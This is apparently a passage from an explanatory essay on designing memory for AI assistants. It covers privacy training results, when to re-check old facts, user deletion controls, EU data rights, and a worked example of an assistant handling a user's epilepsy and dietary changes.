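Rules decide what reaches a model, but the model still decides how much of it to repeat. *It Takes Two* describes SELFCI, the training method that greatly reduced a small Qwen model's violations on CIMemories. Each training task comes with some facts that belong in the answer and some that don't. The model writes out why each fact should go in or stay out. Two copies of it then act as teachers. One reads the reasons for including the needed facts, the other reads the reasons for withholding the rest, and training moves the model's choice of each next word towards both. With fixed teachers, the target probability is proportional to

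$$\pi_{\text{allow}}^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{disallow}}^{1-\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{allow}}$ and $\pi_{\text{disallow}}$ are the probabilities the teachers give to a word, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Suppose the including teacher gives "epilepsy" a probability of 0.4 and the withholding teacher gives it 0.001. The formula gives 0.02. A word to which both give 0.3 gets 0.3, so a word needs support from both teachers to remain likely.

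The table shows how often answers contained the needed facts, and how often they did so without revealing any that they shouldn't.

| Model | Needed facts, before → after | Needed facts and no others, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.2% → 62.2% | 23.3% → 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6% → 81.1% | 34.8% → 66.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 56.4% → 56.7% | 33.4% → 51.0% |
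| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8% → 64.1% | 36.2% → 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.9% → 68.5% | 18.4% → 49.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 68.5% → 58.6% | 27.4% → 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.3% → 69.3% | 26.0% → 57.3% |

On average, fully correct answers rose from about 28% to 54%. The paper presents this as privacy without a loss of usefulness, but four of the seven models became less likely to include what the recipient needed. On a separate test with agents that use tools, leakage fell in six of the seven models but still ranged from 21% to 47%.

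These models are all small, and the training data is synthetic, with a clear label on every fact, though people disagree about such labels. SELFCI also concerns what a model tells others, so it might keep Maya's epilepsy out of an email without improving an answer that only she reads.

### Letting old facts lose their force

Separating contexts doesn't help when a memory is in the right place but out of date. The cheapest remedy is to date every entry, but a designer also has to estimate how quickly facts of each kind stop being true. If this happens at a steady rate of $r$ per year, the probability that a fact still holds after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. By the earlier threshold for asking, with a question costing $c$ and a mistake costing $L$, the assistant should check the fact once

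$$t > \frac{-\ln(1-c/L)}{r}$$

If Maya makes a lasting change to her diet about once in five years, $r$ is 0.2 per year. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a question, the assistant should check after about six months. The steady rate is a simplification, since people change more after events such as a divorce than in a quiet year.

This calculation covers only mistakes from keeping a fact too long, but deleting the record of a nut allergy too soon could kill her. So the system should treat expired entries as uncertain, and some entries should expire only if the user says so.

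Keeping provenance, a record of where a belief came from, also helps, because correcting a mistake like the one about golf requires the original evidence. Liu's system automatically excludes a memory once newer information supersedes it or any of its sources.

But provenance makes the record more revealing. A list of whom Maya ate with, where and when exposes much more than a note that she likes steak. A designer could reduce this privacy risk by deleting exact details once they no longer affect any conclusion, but would then be unable to recheck the conclusions drawn from them.

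Some users want the assistant to check with them before it uses what it remembers. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, a participant who reported bad experiences with memory every three or four days said the companion's use of memories would be more acceptable "if he asked me before using them". Another participant cared more about being able to mark a memory as outdated or wrong. These are individual opinions, and they are consistent with being asked bothering some people more than others. Confirmation also works badly for painful subjects. "Are you still getting divorced?" would have bothered Del Rosario at least as much as the remarks he complained about. If the divorce is irrelevant to the request, the assistant should leave it out.

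People may also want a fresh start without losing their history. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) studied people who built their own support chatbots. One participant suggested blocking certain memories for a while and reactivating them later, because people's willingness to hear about the past changes with their emotional state. That would suit the man with the files about his depression. Another participant in the study wanted to preserve everything.

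Some software already has a similar feature. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined the code of twelve AI companion projects. One of them, Ombre-Brain, scores memories and can move the low-scoring ones into an archive. Archiving makes a memory harder to reach but doesn't necessarily delete it. The program also selects what to archive using its own scores, whereas the participant wanted to make that choice.

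### Deleting a fact and ceasing to act on it

Someone who tells an assistant to "forget" something could mean any of several things.

| What the user wants | What happens to the record | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop mentioning it | The record stays | It may still shape answers silently |
| Stop using it | The record stays but no longer enters prompts | A change of settings may bring it back |
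| Delete the memory | The entry goes but its source stays | The system may infer it again |
| Delete the memory and its sources | Both go, perhaps after a delay | The user loses the history too |

ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" is closest to the first row. OpenAI says it makes ChatGPT refer to the information less in future but leaves the original source in place. This wouldn't fully address Joshua Joseph's worry that a user's money troubles could influence career advice without being mentioned in it.

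To remove a saved memory completely, a ChatGPT user has to delete the memory and the chat where it came up, and remove it from any files, connected apps and other places where it appears. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Switching memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches it back on. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research showing that people often misunderstand what deletion accomplishes.

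When a user changes, it is usually better to stop acting on a memory than to delete it, as with the cyclist who broke a leg. Deletion is better when the record itself endangers the user, as it would if a violent partner could open the account.

### Models that people can inspect

Long before chatbots, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that people should be able to examine a system's model of them, see the reasons for each conclusion in it and correct it. She calls such user models scrutable. Her designs store each piece of evidence with its source and draw a conclusion only when a program needs one, so different programs can interpret the same evidence differently. A calendar might use only what Maya has said, while a restaurant finder might also use her bookings.

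ChatGPT now offers part of this. Users can correct its summary of them. A list of sources sometimes appears below an answer, and users may be able to mark a source as relevant or not. But OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and the sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. Even if Maya corrects everything she can see, ChatGPT might still recommend steakhouses because of a factor it doesn't show.

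She can also avoid memory for a single conversation. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the user chooses between a personalised and an unpersonalised version before typing and can't switch afterwards. Neither version creates memories unless the user saves the chat, which turns it into an ordinary one. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Unpersonalised chat is a good way to get an answer free of old assumptions, such as the steak, but it also leaves out the epilepsy. ChatGPT may still use limited information from earlier chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even in an unpersonalised chat or with memory off.

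It is unclear how many people use these controls, as the nearest figures count memories rather than people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 of 2,050 ChatGPT memories, or 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates, although OpenAI's help page at the time told users that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers. The system therefore adds nearly everything on the list without being asked, which leaves users to find its mistakes. This doesn't mean that people ignore the controls, since someone who never asks the assistant to remember anything might still check the list every week.

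Visible memory seems worth having. *What should AI forget?* cites a study in which people judged a chatbot with memory less favourably when they couldn't see the memory and more favourably when they could. But the paper's main objection to user control is fair: people have to notice what the system shouldn't have kept and fix it one memory at a time, so controls are most useful when the defaults are already good.

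### Legal rights over a profile

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their data regardless of which controls a company provides. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for using it. There are exceptions, such as for data needed in legal claims.

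The phrase about purpose matters for someone who has changed. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers were his personal data, but that the right to correction didn't let him correct wrong answers after the exam, because they accurately showed what he had known on the day. Similarly, "Maya booked a steakhouse in March 2024" will always be accurate, but "Maya likes steakhouses" can become inaccurate if the assistant uses it to choose tonight's restaurant. A company that keeps dated evidence separate from its conclusions should therefore also find it easier to meet its legal duties.

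Inferred traits count as personal data when they relate to an identifiable person. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, apply the rights of correction and erasure to a profile as well as to the data behind it. But in one of their examples, a profile puts a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if he never develops the disease, because it stated only a probability. He may still add a statement of his own. On that reasoning, Maya could dispute "likes steak" more easily than "70% likely to enjoy steak", even if both lead to the same restaurant recommendation.

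Article 18 comes close to the idea of ceasing to act. Someone who contests the accuracy of their data can require the company to restrict its use while the company checks it. During that time the company may store the data but can do little else with it.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. This lets people avoid an outdated profile, but only by giving up personalisation in that system. The article doesn't entitle them to separate profiles for work and home. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot belongs to one of these platforms or search engines.

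### One design, and Maya's two cases

A workable assistant could combine these parts as follows.

1. It stores what happened, with the date, the source, the people involved and the purpose, and keeps its own guesses separate.
2. When a request arrives, it works out who will read the answer and what the answer is for. If that is unclear and a mistake would be costly, it asks.
3. If anyone other than the user will read the answer, the software removes private memories that the user hasn't released to them.
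4. From the rest, it selects what bears on the purpose. When only the user will read the answer, it also considers a short list of safety facts that the user allows across every wall.
5. If a selected memory is old or conflicts with newer evidence, it gives an answer that works either way, or asks.
6. It shows what it used, and doesn't count choices it steered as fresh evidence.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on invented users, which doesn't show that they would work well together. Working out the purpose is probably the weakest step. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models that could recognise the right reply for a situation still often wrote the wrong one, so the software should enforce the third step before the model writes anything.

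Maya first asks for an email to her colleagues about a rota change. She has named the readers, so the assistant doesn't ask who they are. The software removes the information about her epilepsy, which she shared with the assistant privately. The audience rule allows the information about her comedy because her colleagues already know about it, but the assistant ignores it because it is irrelevant to the rota. The assistant writes the email in her usual plain style, using what it knows about her job.

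Maya then asks for a message to her manager explaining why she needs fewer night shifts. The reason is her epilepsy, which the manager doesn't know about. The message could be useless without it, but including it would disclose a diagnosis without her permission. In a step that only Maya sees, the assistant has to ask whether she wants to mention it. It then has to write the draft from a separate prompt that contains only what she has agreed to share. If she says yes, her permission covers only this fact and this manager, so the next email to the whole ward leaves it out again.

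In her second case, the record shows that she used to book steakhouses but that her last five restaurants were vegetarian. It also includes the dates and, where available, who ate with her. When she asks for somewhere to take the family on Friday, the assistant suggests a vegetarian restaurant. It doesn't ask why she has been choosing them, because the suggestion is reasonable whether she has given up meat, her daughter has, or neither has.

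Next she wants the assistant to book lunch with a colleague. Now the reason matters, because a steakhouse would be fine if only her daughter has stopped eating meat. The assistant could avoid the question by choosing a restaurant that serves both meat and vegetarian dishes. If the colleague has suggested a steakhouse, it should ask her, because it is making a booking rather than a list for her to look through.

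If Maya answers that her daughter is now a vegetarian, the assistant stores that for family meals and keeps suggesting steakhouses for meals with other people. If Maya says she has given up meat herself, the assistant records that her taste for steakhouses ended on that date. It keeps the old bookings but stops using them to make suggestions, however many there are.

In the spring she asks for a steakhouse. The assistant may mention once that she had given up meat, then finds her a restaurant. It doesn't require the explanation it would ask for under Lang's co-reasoning before changing its picture of her, because she can have dinner without settling what she values. It records one steak dinner, with the date, and leaves open whether she has gone back to eating meat.
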